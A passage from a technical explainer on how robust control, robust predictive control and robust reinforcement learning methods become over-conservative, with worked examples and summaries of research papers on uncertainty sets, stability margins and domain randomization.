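A simple loop shows why a larger W2 makes the system slower. Let L = ω_c/(jω), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. This loop corrects a deviation at a rate proportional to its size, and most of the deviation disappears within a few multiples of 1/ω_c seconds, so a larger ω_c means a faster loop. The magnitude of T is 1/√(1 + (ω/ω_c)²). If W2 is 2 at 10 rad/s, this magnitude must be below one half there, which limits ω_c to 5.8 rad/s. Doubling W2 to 4 lowers the bound on the magnitude to one quarter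 and the limit on ω_c to 2.6 rad/s.

Other controllers can trade speed against other qualities, but no controller can guarantee any reduction of disturbances across the whole set at frequencies where |W2| is 1 or more. A guaranteed reduction would need |S| + |W2 T| < 1, but at these frequencies the sum is at least |S| + |T|, which is at least 1 because S + T = 1. Raising W2 lowers the frequency at which this limit begins.

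### The price of assuming a longer delay

Suppose the nominal model has no delay, but the true system responds up to τ seconds late. A delay of τ multiplies each sine wave by exp(−jωτ), so the relative error is |exp(−jωτ) − 1|, which equals 2 sin(ωτ/2) until it reaches its maximum of 2. The error is small for slow signals and reaches 1 when ωτ = π/3, at a frequency of about 1.05/τ. Above that frequency, the model error can be as large as the model's own response, so T must stay below 1.

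This frequency is about 10.5 rad/s for an assumed delay of up to 0.1 s, and about 2.6 rad/s for up to 0.4 s. The table compares both assumptions for the loop L = ω_c/(jω). For each, the designer finds the largest ω_c that passes the stability test and uses half of it to leave room for performance. The last two columns show how much of a disturbance at 1 rad/s gets through.

| Longest delay assumed | Largest ω_c that passes | ω_c used | Guaranteed share | Realised share if the delay is 0.1 s |
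|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 14.8 rad/s | 7.4 rad/s | 15% | 14% |
| 0.4 s | 3.7 rad/s | 1.85 rad/s | 73% | 50% |

If the delay is 0.1 s, the slower loop lets through about three and a half times as much of this disturbance as the faster one. The faster loop is unstable, however, if the delay is 0.4 s. Even at 0.1 s, it roughly doubles any disturbance near 13 rad/s, while the slower loop never amplifies a disturbance by more than about 18 per cent. The faster loop is the better choice only if most disturbances are slow.

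Designers can unintentionally make a controller more cautious by simplifying the weight. Design software requires a formula for W2, and a simple one that covers every delay up to 0.1 s is 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), with s = jω. This formula lies above the true error curve at every frequency, as required, but it reaches 1 at 5.4 rad/s instead of 10.5 rad/s, which nearly halves the range of frequencies in which the designer can guarantee any improvement. A more complicated formula would follow the curve more closely but would usually produce a more complicated controller.

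### Errors that cannot happen

The uncertainty set P(1 + ΔW2) also contains many systems that no delay could produce. At each frequency, the possible delays trace an arc in the complex plane, while ΔW2 fills a disk. This difference in shape matters little in the example, though it matters much more in other systems. By direct calculation, the loop tolerates any delay up to 0.1 s as long as ω_c is below 15.7 rad/s, and the disk test gives a limit of 14.8 rad/s. Almost all the lost speed comes from assuming 0.4 s.

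The stability test above is a case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their largest amplifications is below 1. The theorem is simple to apply because it uses only the size of the unknown part, but it therefore has to allow for every perturbation of that size. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) reviews its use for the electronic converters that connect equipment such as solar panels to the power grid. Some studies in that field apply the theorem even when both parts are known. The review describes the result as very conservative and notes that engineers could check the complete loop's stability directly.

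*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) computes the classical and disk margins for the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). If only the gain varies, the loop stays stable until the gain reaches 3.6 times its nominal value, but the disk test guarantees stability only up to 1.59 times. If the gain may double and nothing else changes, an engineer relying on the disk test would redesign a loop that already works. For timing errors alone, the two margins are close, at 29.1 and 25.8 degrees. The disk test also covers gain and timing errors that occur together, so its gain limit of 1.59 is conservative only if the timing does not change.

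The small-gain test, which uses only the size of the error, can be even more conservative when a system has several uncertain parts. Suppose a system has two uncertain components. Signals from the second reach the first ten times larger, and signals from the first reach the second ten times smaller. A signal that passes through both returns multiplied by 10 × 0.1 = 1 and by the two errors, so the system stays stable as long as both errors are below 1. The small-gain test uses only the larger amplification, 10, so it certifies only errors below 0.1. It treats the two components as one unknown block, in which an error of 0.1 could connect the first component's input directly to the second's output, even though the real system has no such connection.

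*Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) introduced the structured singular value, μ, to use this kind of knowledge. The designer lists the uncertain parts and states which signals each one affects. The smallest perturbation with this structure that destabilizes the loop has size 1/μ, so a lower μ means a larger margin. In the example with two components, μ is 1, whereas the small-gain value is 10. The robust performance condition is also a μ condition, with the performance target treated as a second, fictitious source of uncertainty.

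Even a partly structured description of model error can leave out useful knowledge. *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022) studies systems in which the same unknown block appears twice. In a randomly generated example, treating the two copies as independent made μ about 1.7 times as large at one frequency, so the calculated margin there was about 40 per cent too small. The effect on the overall margin can be smaller, because the frequency with the highest μ determines that margin.

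Such a mistake can also mislead engineers about what causes an instability. In *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows*, Bhattacharjee, Mushtaq and colleagues (2024) analysed air flowing between two plates and treated the nonlinear part of the flow equations as the uncertainty. At subsonic speeds, the estimated stability margin was larger when the analysis kept the known structure of these terms than when it ignored that structure. They warn that the unstructured analysis might predict instabilities that the flow equations do not permit.

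### Limits of the tighter tests

A stability test that ignores the sign of an error can be too conservative. *Robust Stability Analysis of an Uncertain Aircraft Model with Scalar Parametric Uncertainty* (Aslam, Shoaib and colleagues, 2021) models a combat aircraft whose centre of gravity may lie ahead of or behind its nominal position. An exact calculation shows that the controlled aircraft stays stable if the centre moves up to 0.513 m backwards or 16.35 m forwards. The small-gain test certifies 0.509 m in either direction, which is almost exact for backward shifts but far too strict for forward ones. The 16.35 m figure has no practical meaning, since the wing averages only 5.7 m from front to back. But a test that does not certify a forward shift of 1 m could still lead a designer to weaken a good controller.

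The structured singular value would not solve this problem by itself, because it also measures perturbations by size, regardless of sign. Even an exact test cannot give a symmetric margin above 0.513 m. The designer would have to move the nominal value to the middle of the centre of gravity's actual range. Aslam and colleagues instead used the Popov criterion, a test for parameters that are unknown but constant, and obtained much less conservative limits. The small-gain test also covers parameters that change arbitrarily fast, which the centre of gravity does not do.

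Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large problem. Engineers calculate an upper and a lower bound instead. For the upper bound, they rescale the signals between the uncertain parts to make the largest amplification as small as possible. In the example with two components, changing one signal's units by a factor of ten turns the amplifications of 10 and 0.1 into 1 and 1, and the bound is exact. *dkpy* (2025), a paper on a Python package for this kind of design, notes that engineers evaluate the upper bound over a grid of frequencies. This can miss a sharp peak between two grid points, which makes the design less safe than it seems.

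The upper bound gives the margin a designer can rely on. If the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is 1, the loop is stable for all errors smaller than 0.5, and an error of size 1 can make it unstable. The bounds don't show whether errors in between can do so, so a cautious designer uses 0.5 and may give up half of the true margin. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes that the gap between μ and its usual upper bound has no general limit.

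Real parameters, such as a mass or a stiffness, make the calculation harder. A designer can treat them as complex numbers and use the standard upper bound, but this adds timing errors that real parameters cannot cause. *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty* (Young, Newlin and Doyle, 1991) tests an upper bound that uses the fact that the parameters are real. This bound is never worse than the standard one and is often much better. On random problems built to resemble control systems, the upper and lower bounds were usually close, but a few gaps were large, and one can construct problems with arbitrarily large gaps. The paper concludes that the bounds were often accurate enough for engineering, but not in a significant number of cases of interest.

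They also tried to close the gaps by splitting a parameter's range in two, computing bounds for each half and repeating the process where necessary. With crude bounds, the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of parameters, and many problems remained unsolved after 1,000 steps, whereas every test problem finished fairly quickly when the bounds were better. The results were encouraging for problems of up to about 100 parameters, but the worst case is still exponential.

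When all the uncertain parameters are real, μ can also jump after a tiny change in the model. The resulting margin is of little use if it depends on the last digits of a measured coefficient. Young and colleagues describe how to remove the jumps by adding a small complex error to each real parameter. This makes the uncertainty set slightly larger than the parameters alone require, but real systems nearly always have a small unmodelled timing error anyway.

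### Keeping room for disturbances

Robust predictive control shows its caution as distance. The controller replans at every step and must keep the state within fixed limits despite disturbances. A common method plans a path z as if there were no disturbances, and a simple feedback rule then pulls the actual state x back towards z. If e = x − z is the remaining error, e' is its value one step later and w is the disturbance, a typical rule gives

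e' = 0.8e + w.

If w is never larger than w̄, the worst case is a disturbance of size w̄ in the same direction at every step. The error then builds up to w̄(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5w̄. To keep x between −1 and 1, the planner must keep z at least 5w̄ away from both limits, which engineers call constraint tightening. If w̄ is 0.1, this margin is 0.5, and z must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If w̄ is 0.2, the margin is 1.0, and z must stay at 0. If w̄ is any larger, no plan satisfies the tightened limits, so the optimisation problem that the controller solves at each step is infeasible.

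The controller can fail before that point, because a plan must also reach a safe region from the current state within the planning horizon. *Anytime Primal--Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) therefore solves for the largest disturbance bound that still allows such a plan from the current state. This problem stays simple because the reserved distance grows in proportion to the bound. An engineer can compare the result with the assumed bound to see how close the controller is to failing.

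The first small increase in robustness barely reduces performance in the scalar example, but it does reduce performance when a process works best at a limit, such as a top speed or a maximum temperature. In the example here, each 0.01 added to the disturbance bound moves the plan another 0.05 away from the limit. If the true bound is 0.05 and the designer assumes 0.1, the planned state can reach only 0.5 instead of 0.75.

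The factor of 5 depends on the feedback rule as well as on the disturbances. Suppose the system is x' = x + u + w, where u is the input. The rule above then removes 20 per cent of the error at each step. If it removed 50 per cent, the error would reach at most 2w̄, and the reserve for a disturbance bound of 0.2 would be 0.4 instead of 1.0. The largest correction would be w̄ under either rule, so the stronger rule needs no extra reserve on the input. With random disturbances, however, its average squared correction would be three times as large. If the reserve leaves too little room, a designer can therefore try stronger feedback, which uses more control effort, before deciding that the assumed disturbance is too large.

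### A quadrotor near a wall

Some disturbances have no fixed maximum, so engineers describe them by a mean and a covariance and accept a small risk of crossing a limit. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when these statistics are wrong. They simulated a small quadrotor drone whose target is the corner where a wall meets the floor, with a steady wind blowing it towards both surfaces. The risk rule requires the average over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes to stay on the safe side of each limit at each moment.

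Their robust controller guards against every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a set distance of the nominal values. The distance is the Gelbrich distance, which equals the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. The radius is 0.006, about 14 per cent of the overall size of the nominal disturbance. As in the scalar example, errors build up over time, and in the long run the radius for the position error is about 27 times as large, at 0.160. The distance that the drone must plan to keep from the wall has two parts:

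- For the nominal disturbance, 2 times the standard deviation of 4.8 cm, or about 0.10 m.
- For the ambiguity set, 0.160 divided by √0.2, or about 0.36 m.

The robust controller therefore plans to stay about 0.45 m from the wall, while the nominal controller plans to stay 0.10 m away.

Sun and colleagues placed the true mean and covariance at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the assumed radius from the nominal values. They tried four distribution shapes at each distance and simulated 2,000 flights for each combination. They compared five controllers. The first ignores the possible error, and the second only enlarges the covariance. The third uses the Gelbrich ambiguity set, and the fourth uses a smaller Wasserstein ambiguity set of the same radius. The fifth is an oracle that is given the true mean and covariance. In the table, "unclear" means that the 95 per cent confidence intervals include the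 risk limit.

| Controller | Risk at 0 | Risk at 0.5 | Risk at 1 | Risk at 1.5 | Cost compared with nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | within limit | unclear | over limit | over limit | – |
| Larger covariance | within limit | lower than nominal | unclear | over limit | +0.7%* |
| Gelbrich set | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit | +17 to 18% |
| Wasserstein set | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit | about +15%† |
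| Oracle | within limit | within limit | within limit | within limit | less than +2% |

\* Heavy-tailed disturbances at 1 times the radius.
† Gaussian disturbances at up to 1 times the radius, and heavy-tailed ones at 1 times the radius.

The shape of the distribution made little difference. The detailed results below are for one case, a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution at exactly the assumed radius. A negative risk means that the average of the worst outcomes is on the safe side.

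| Controller | Worst risk | Highest share of flights over a limit | Cost compared with nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | +0.013 | 14% | – |
| Larger covariance | +0.001 | 9.2% | +0.7% |
| Gelbrich set | −0.065 | 0.45% | +17.4% |
| Wasserstein set | −0.042 | 1.2% | +14.6% |
| Oracle | −0.012 | 3.2% | +1.1% |

When the nominal statistics are right, the nominal controller already meets the risk limit, so the robust controller's extra cost of 17 to 18 per cent is all over-conservatism. When the error equals the assumed radius, the robust controller's cost is still about 16 per cent higher than the oracle's. Part of this gap arises because the wind direction is unknown, so the ambiguity set covers a shift of the mean in every direction. But some of the caution is unnecessary even at this error, since the worst fifth of outcomes at the wall still averaged about 0.34 m on the safe side. The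 controller also met the limit when the error was 1.5 times the radius, outside the set it was designed for.

A smaller radius might therefore have been enough for these disturbances, but the experiment kept the robust controller's radius fixed, so it does not show how much smaller. The robust controller came closest to breaking its limit on downward speed, early in the descent, so a radius chosen for the wall alone could be too small to keep the speed within that limit.

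Enlarging the covariance added the least to the cost, only 0.7 per cent, but it failed because most of the true error was a shift in the mean, caused by the wind. The oracle, which was given the shift, handled it with a cost increase of 1.1 per cent. An engineer who can measure the prevailing wind may therefore gain more from doing so than from adjusting the radius.

Whether a controller passes also depends on the risk rule. The nominal controller broke the rule at 1 times the radius, but at most 14 per cent of its flights were over any one limit at any one time. It would have passed a rule that allowed violations in up to 20 per cent of flights. Sun and colleagues used the stricter rule because it also accounts for how far a flight goes over the limit and is easier to compute with. They put the target exactly in the corner to make the effect of the margins visible. A drone with a target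 in open space would lose much less. Their guarantee requires disturbances to be independent from one step to the next, so it covers a steady wind but not gusts that last for several steps, and a larger radius would not change that.

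## Why do robust policies in Markov decision processes expect too much harm?

The quadrotor stayed far from the wall because its controller allowed for errors that build up over many steps. Harm builds up similarly in a robust Markov decision process, where the imaginary adversary may worsen every transition. If the adversary can change only 1 per cent of each transition, the policy's effective planning horizon may still shrink from about 100 steps to 50. The usual uncertainty sets also allow every state to be at its worst at once, even when the real errors could never combine in that way.

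### One step of the calculation

The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward that the best policy can expect to collect from s onwards. A reward t steps ahead counts for g^t times its size, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. Under the nominal model P₀, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + g × Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and the sum is the expected value of the next state s′. The robust Bellman equation replaces this sum with the lowest one that the adversary can produce from the uncertainty set U(s, a):

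V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + g × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for every V(s), computes the right-hand side for each state, and uses the results as the next guesses. Each update of a state is called a "backup". Every round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most g, so the guesses converge to the solution.

Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their expected value is 7.4, and with g = 0.99 the ordinary backup gives 7.33. If the adversary controls 10 per cent of the transition, it sends that share to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66, and the robust backup gives 6.59. In the next round, the states that lead here use 6.59 instead of 7.33, and the adversary takes another 10 per cent from them. Each backup therefore reduces values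 that earlier backups have already reduced.

### How a small radius shortens the horizon

The set in this example is a contamination set. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability R the adversary picks any state it likes. The fraction R acts as the radius. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, V_min, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

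V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + g(1 − R) × Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + gR × V_min ].

If V_min is 0, the last term disappears, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of g(1 − R) instead of g. The robust policy is therefore the nominal policy computed with a smaller discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards.

A discount factor g gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − g) steps, beyond which rewards count for little. With g = 0.99, setting R to 0.01 lowers the discount factor to 0.9801 and shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Longer horizons shrink by a larger fraction. The same R shortens a 10-step horizon to 9.2 steps and a 1,000-step horizon to 91.

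This can change what the policy does. Suppose the designer can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in 50 steps. At g = 0.99, the later reward has a present value of 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 1.21, so waiting is better. At 0.9801, its present value is 0.73, so the robust policy takes the immediate reward. If the nominal model is right, the designer loses 17 per cent of the achievable value. The policy switches to the immediate reward once R reaches about 0.004, which few engineers would call a large model error. But if something really does ruin 1 per cent of the steps, taking the immediate reward is correct.

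When V_min is not 0, the term gR × V_min adds the same amount at every step, whatever the state and action. In a task that never ends, this does not affect which policy is best, so the contamination set still only shortens the horizon. In a task that can end, the term also affects how quickly the policy ends the task, sometimes in a dangerous way.

### Transitions that cannot happen

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to implausible transitions. A gust can push a drone to a nearby position, but a contamination set also lets the adversary move it to any other position. Hwang and Hong propose an "adjacent" set, in which the adversary still controls a fraction R of each transition but can choose only among neighbouring states. A state is a neighbour if some action can reach it from the current state in one step under the nominal model.

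They illustrate the difference with a grid that has a cliff along one side. In a simplified version, a robot can reach its goal in 13 steps along the edge of the cliff or in 17 steps well away from it. Each step costs 1, a fall costs 100 and ends the trip, and there is no discounting. R is 0.01. On the longer route, a push to a neighbouring state adds at most two steps.

| Uncertainty set | Cost along the edge | Cost away from the edge |
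|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 13 | 17 |
| Contamination set | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Adjacent set | 24.5 | 17.3 |

Under the contamination set, the robot can fall off the cliff from anywhere, so every extra step adds the same risk. The robust policy therefore takes the shorter route along the edge, as the nominal policy does. The contamination set makes the safe route appear far more dangerous than it is, and the resulting policy gives no extra protection against the real danger. With the adjacent set, only steps beside the cliff carry a risk of falling, so the robot takes the safe route.

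Hwang and Hong found this pattern when they trained policies on the cliff task. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, produced a policy that moved along the very edge, while the policies from their two algorithms based on the adjacent set kept away from it. They tested these policies, and others trained on a frozen lake with holes in the ice, by replacing some actions with random ones. The adjacent-set policies stayed robust, but those from ordinary Q-learning and a version based on the contamination set did not.

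In larger problems, an algorithm can't list every neighbour, so Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent to make the cost as high as possible. At each step, this agent acts from the main agent's current state, and the algorithm treats the state it reaches as the worst neighbour. They compared neural-network versions of this method with contamination-based ones on simulated control tasks, training five policies for each algorithm and task and testing each policy 100 times. The contamination-based versions had difficulty learning a robust policy. The adjacent-set versions learned more reliably, and in some of the perturbed tests they earned more reward than the alternatives. Standard algorithms could still do better when nothing was perturbed. On three simulated walking and running robots, training took 7.5 to 8 hours with the pessimistic agent and about 4 hours with the contamination-based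 method.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of implausible transitions. Hwang and Hong had to build the contamination-based neural-network methods themselves, and they estimated the worst value in the whole state space from the most extreme value stored during training, so a single bad estimate could have distorted every backup. Results were similar when they replaced the trained pessimistic agent with one that picked a neighbouring state at random. This suggests that limiting the adversary to neighbouring states matters more than finding the worst of them. But a random neighbour is usually less harmful than the worst one, so part of the improvement may come from less caution overall.

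The adjacent set relies on the nominal model to determine which transitions are possible. If a real gust can carry the drone two cells but the simulator only moves it one, the set gives no protection against landing two cells away.

### What the distance allows

Most robust Markov decision processes limit the adversary by a distance from the nominal probabilities instead of giving it a fixed share of each transition. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, compare three such distances, where P is the adversary's distribution:

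- Total variation is half the sum of |P − P₀| over all next states, which is the amount of probability the adversary moves.
- Chi-square is the sum of (P − P₀)²/P₀.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of P × log(P/P₀), with natural logarithms.

The table below also includes a simpler Wasserstein distance than the root-mean-square version used for linear quadratic control. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, then adds up the results.

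Suppose a breakdown has a 1 per cent probability at each step under the nominal model. The table shows how far the adversary can raise that probability under each distance.

| Distance | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2% | 11% | 100% |
| Chi-square | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| KL divergence | 3% | 8% | 36% |
| Wasserstein, breakdown state 1 unit away | 2% | 11% | 100% |
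| Wasserstein, breakdown state 10 units away | 1% | 2% | 11% |

These differences grow over a long task. Under the nominal model, the machine has a 61 per cent chance of running for 50 steps without a breakdown. A KL radius of 0.01 lowers this to 25 per cent, and a radius of 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. At a radius of 0.1, a reward that depends on 50 steps without a breakdown would therefore add almost nothing to a policy's calculated value.

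The distances also differ in which next states the adversary may use. Under total variation, as under contamination, it can move probability to states that the nominal model rules out. It can also do this under the Wasserstein distance, but moving probability to a more distant state increases the distance more. It cannot do this under chi-square or KL, because both distances become infinite when P is positive where P₀ is 0. Chi-square and KL sets therefore exclude impossible transitions automatically, as the adjacent set does, but only on the basis of the action taken.

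A KL set can still be extremely pessimistic about transitions that are possible but rare. If the adversary puts all the probability on one next state with nominal probability q, the divergence is log(1/q). Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* shows that once the radius reaches log(1/p), the adversary can force the worst possible next state every time. The problem then reduces to guarding against the worst possible path.

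The threshold is 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. Above the threshold, the exact probabilities no longer matter, so a breakdown that happens once in a thousand steps counts as much as one that happens every other step. Raising the radius further has no effect. The number of samples needed to learn the policy also no longer depends on the accuracy required, because the algorithm only has to discover which next states are possible, which takes on the order of 1/p samples for each state and action.

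A radius below the threshold can still be too large. At the threshold, the adversary controls every transition, but it can control many of them at much smaller radii. If a machine fails half the time in one state, a radius of 0.7 is enough to make failure certain there, even if rarer events elsewhere put the threshold for the whole problem at 6.9.

### Every state at its worst

Even if an uncertainty set allows only plausible changes to each transition, it can still allow implausible combinations of them. Suppose a robot can reach its goal either by passing through three doors in a row, each of which is a state, or by taking a detour that always lasts 20 minutes. A door takes 1 minute, or 11 if it is jammed. The building manager knows that at most one door is jammed at any time.

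A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst case for each state separately, so each door may take up to 11 minutes regardless of the others. Working back from the goal, robust value iteration gives worst-case times of 11, 22 and 33 minutes from the third, second and first doors. The robust policy therefore takes the 20-minute detour. But the doors can never take more than 13 minutes in total, so the detour wastes at least 7 minutes, and 17 when no door is jammed.

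The calculation is easy because the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in the others, so an algorithm can find the worst case for each state separately. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that robust value iteration then solves the problem in polynomial time for a broad class of uncertainty sets, which means the computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

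In the stricter of the two forms of rectangularity, the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. In an example from Grand-Clément, two actions lead from a starting state to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with an unknown probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p. If the adversary may choose separately for each action, it sends both to the bad state. Every policy then has a guaranteed value of 0, so the worst-case value does not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

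In the looser form, called s-rectangular, the adversary chooses separately for each state but must respect the links between actions in the same state. A policy that picks each of the two actions with equal probability then reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. With g = 0.99, its guaranteed value is 24.9, half of what the designer could get by knowing that one of the actions always works. This form does not help with the doors, because the link there is between different states.

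Most real systems stay the same over time, but assuming this does not reduce the caution as long as the set of models is rectangular. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter kind of rectangular set and note that the worst sequence of models is the same model repeated forever. For a policy that does not change over time, an adversary that must keep one model can therefore do as much damage as one that can change the model from one moment to the next.

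### Coupled sets

A coupled set keeps the links between states. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposed sets of this kind that limit how many states can depart from the nominal model. For the three doors, the limit is one. An algorithm can enforce this limit by including the number of jams still possible in the state. From the last door, the worst case is 11 minutes if the robot has not yet met the jam and 1 minute if it has. From the second door, it is 12 or 2 minutes, and from the first it is 13, so the robot now goes through the doors. Tracking the remaining jams only doubles the number of states, and a limit of k jams would multiply it by k + 1.

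Most links between states are not this simple. If one unknown friction coefficient affects every state, the adversary must choose one coefficient for all of them, and the best choice depends on how often the policy visits each state. For general coupled sets, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard, and computing the structured singular value exactly is also NP-hard.

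Running robust value iteration on a coupled set does not solve this problem. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when rewards are uncertain, the algorithm returns the answer for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the coupled one. Earlier work had shown the same for uncertain transitions. An engineer could specify that only one door can jam and still get 33 minutes, and nothing in the output would show that the software had ignored the restriction.

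Gadot and colleagues found an easier case, in which the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. They put one limit, α, on the size of the whole list of reward errors. Let d be the list of how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. If α limits the square root of the sum of squared errors, then

guaranteed return = nominal return − α × ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of squared visits. The adversary does most damage where the policy goes most often, so a robust policy spreads its visits. With g = 0.99, the discounted visits always add up to 100. A policy that spends them all on one state and action loses 100α, whereas one that spreads them evenly over 100 pairs loses only 10α. If the adversary could instead change every reward by α separately, every policy would lose 100α. The guaranteed return would be much lower, but the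 best policy would be the same as without any robustness.

At the same α, the coupled set is also much smaller than the rectangular one and leaves out more possible errors, so a fair comparison has to vary the radius. Gadot and colleagues did this in a small problem where the true rewards varied together in a way the designer did not know. They compared a coupled set with an s-rectangular one, tested each policy on 1,000 random draws of the rewards, and averaged the worst 5 per cent of results. The coupled set did better on this measure, and its performance depended less on choosing the right radius.

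Uncertain transitions are harder because a change in one state also alters how often the policy visits the others. Li and colleagues propose several methods based on policy gradients, which improve a policy through small adjustments. One method finds the worst case for a fixed policy by moving the adversary's model in small steps toward worse outcomes, with random noise added so that it does not get stuck at a local worst case. It is guaranteed to find the true worst case but is inefficient. A faster method finds the worst case approximately, with an error that grows as the uncertainty set becomes less rectangular. A third method improves the policy itself. The bound on the number of steps it needs to come within ε of the best robust policy grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Each step also requires finding the adversary's reply, which is itself a hard problem.

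These methods matter partly because sets built from data are often coupled. Li and colleagues point out that, with large samples, the smallest sets that contain the true transition probabilities with a given confidence are ellipsoids that link different states. Replacing such an ellipsoid with a rectangular set keeps the computation fast but adds combinations of errors that the data make very unlikely.

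### What a policy without robustness risks

The nominal policy can still be unsafe. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that in some problems with only two possible models, a robust policy's worst-case value exceeds the nominal policy's by at least c/(1 − g), where c is a positive constant. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the values of any two policies differ by at most 1/(1 − g). Up to a constant factor, the nominal policy's worst case can therefore be as bad as an arbitrary policy's.

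This can happen in a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step under the nominal model and 0 at every step under the alternative. The second always gives 0.9. With g = 0.99, the first action is worth 100 under the nominal model and 0 under the alternative, while the second is worth 90 under both. The nominal policy takes the first action and the robust policy takes the second. The robust policy gives up 10 per cent of the value under the nominal model to avoid getting nothing under the alternative, and its average value is higher if the alternative has a probability above 10 per cent.

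The theorem shows only that such problems exist, and changing the second action's reward from 0.9 to 0.01 in the example reverses the result. The robust policy still takes that action, because its guaranteed value of 1 is better than the other action's worst case of 0, but it then loses 99 per cent of the achievable value whenever the nominal model is right. The worst-case rule selects the same action in both versions, which is sensible in the first but very wasteful in the second unless the alternative model is almost certain to be right.

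Panaganti and Kalathil's experiments also show that a large radius is sometimes useful. They trained policies for a frozen-lake game on a model in which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4. In the tests, this probability was 0.2, and random actions replaced the chosen ones between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. They tried total variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6 over 1,000 games, and the policy for a radius of 1.2 won most often at every level of random actions. Total variation cannot exceed 1 by their definition, so the experiment presumably left out the factor of one half. A radius of 1.2 would then still let the adversary redirect 60 per cent of the probability in every transition. They found this radius by trying the policies in the test environments, which a designer usually cannot do before deployment.

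## What happens when a robot policy is trained on too much variation?

Engineers who train robots in simulation seldom let an adversary pick the worst transition at every step. Most use domain randomization, which draws new masses, frictions and delays at the start of each training episode. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, write its objective as

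choose π to maximise the average of V(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from ν.

Here ξ is the list of physical parameters, V(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with those parameters, and ν is the distribution the engineer chooses. A rare bad case has little effect on this average, though it can determine a worst-case design.

### Why averaging can still produce caution

Suppose a walking robot falls if its speed exceeds the floor's grip, g, measured in metres per second. It has to choose one speed without knowing g. Its reward is its speed, or 0 if it falls. The simulator draws g evenly between 1 − w and 1 + w. At a speed v within that range, the robot stays upright with probability (1 + w − v)/(2w), so its average reward is

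v(1 + w − v)/(2w).

This is highest at v = (1 + w)/2. If that speed is below 1 − w, the best choice is 1 − w, the highest speed at which the robot never falls.

| Grip in training | Worst-case speed | Speed with the best average reward | Training floors on which the second policy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
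| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

If the real grip is 1, training on 0.6 to 1.4 reduces the speed by 30 per cent, even though the objective is only an average, because the robot has to use the same speed on floors it cannot tell apart. If it could sense the grip, it would walk at speed g on every floor, and training on a wider range would not slow it down on the real one.

The last row shows that a wider range can also make a policy choose a higher speed. The policy falls on the slipperiest floors because slowing down enough to stay upright there would lose too much reward on the others. On a real floor with a grip of 0.75, the policy trained on 0.6 to 1.4 stays upright at 0.7 m/s, while the one trained on 0.4 to 1.6 falls at 0.8 m/s, although its training included such floors. If a fall scored −1 instead of 0, however, the average-reward policy would choose the worst-case speed in every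 row.

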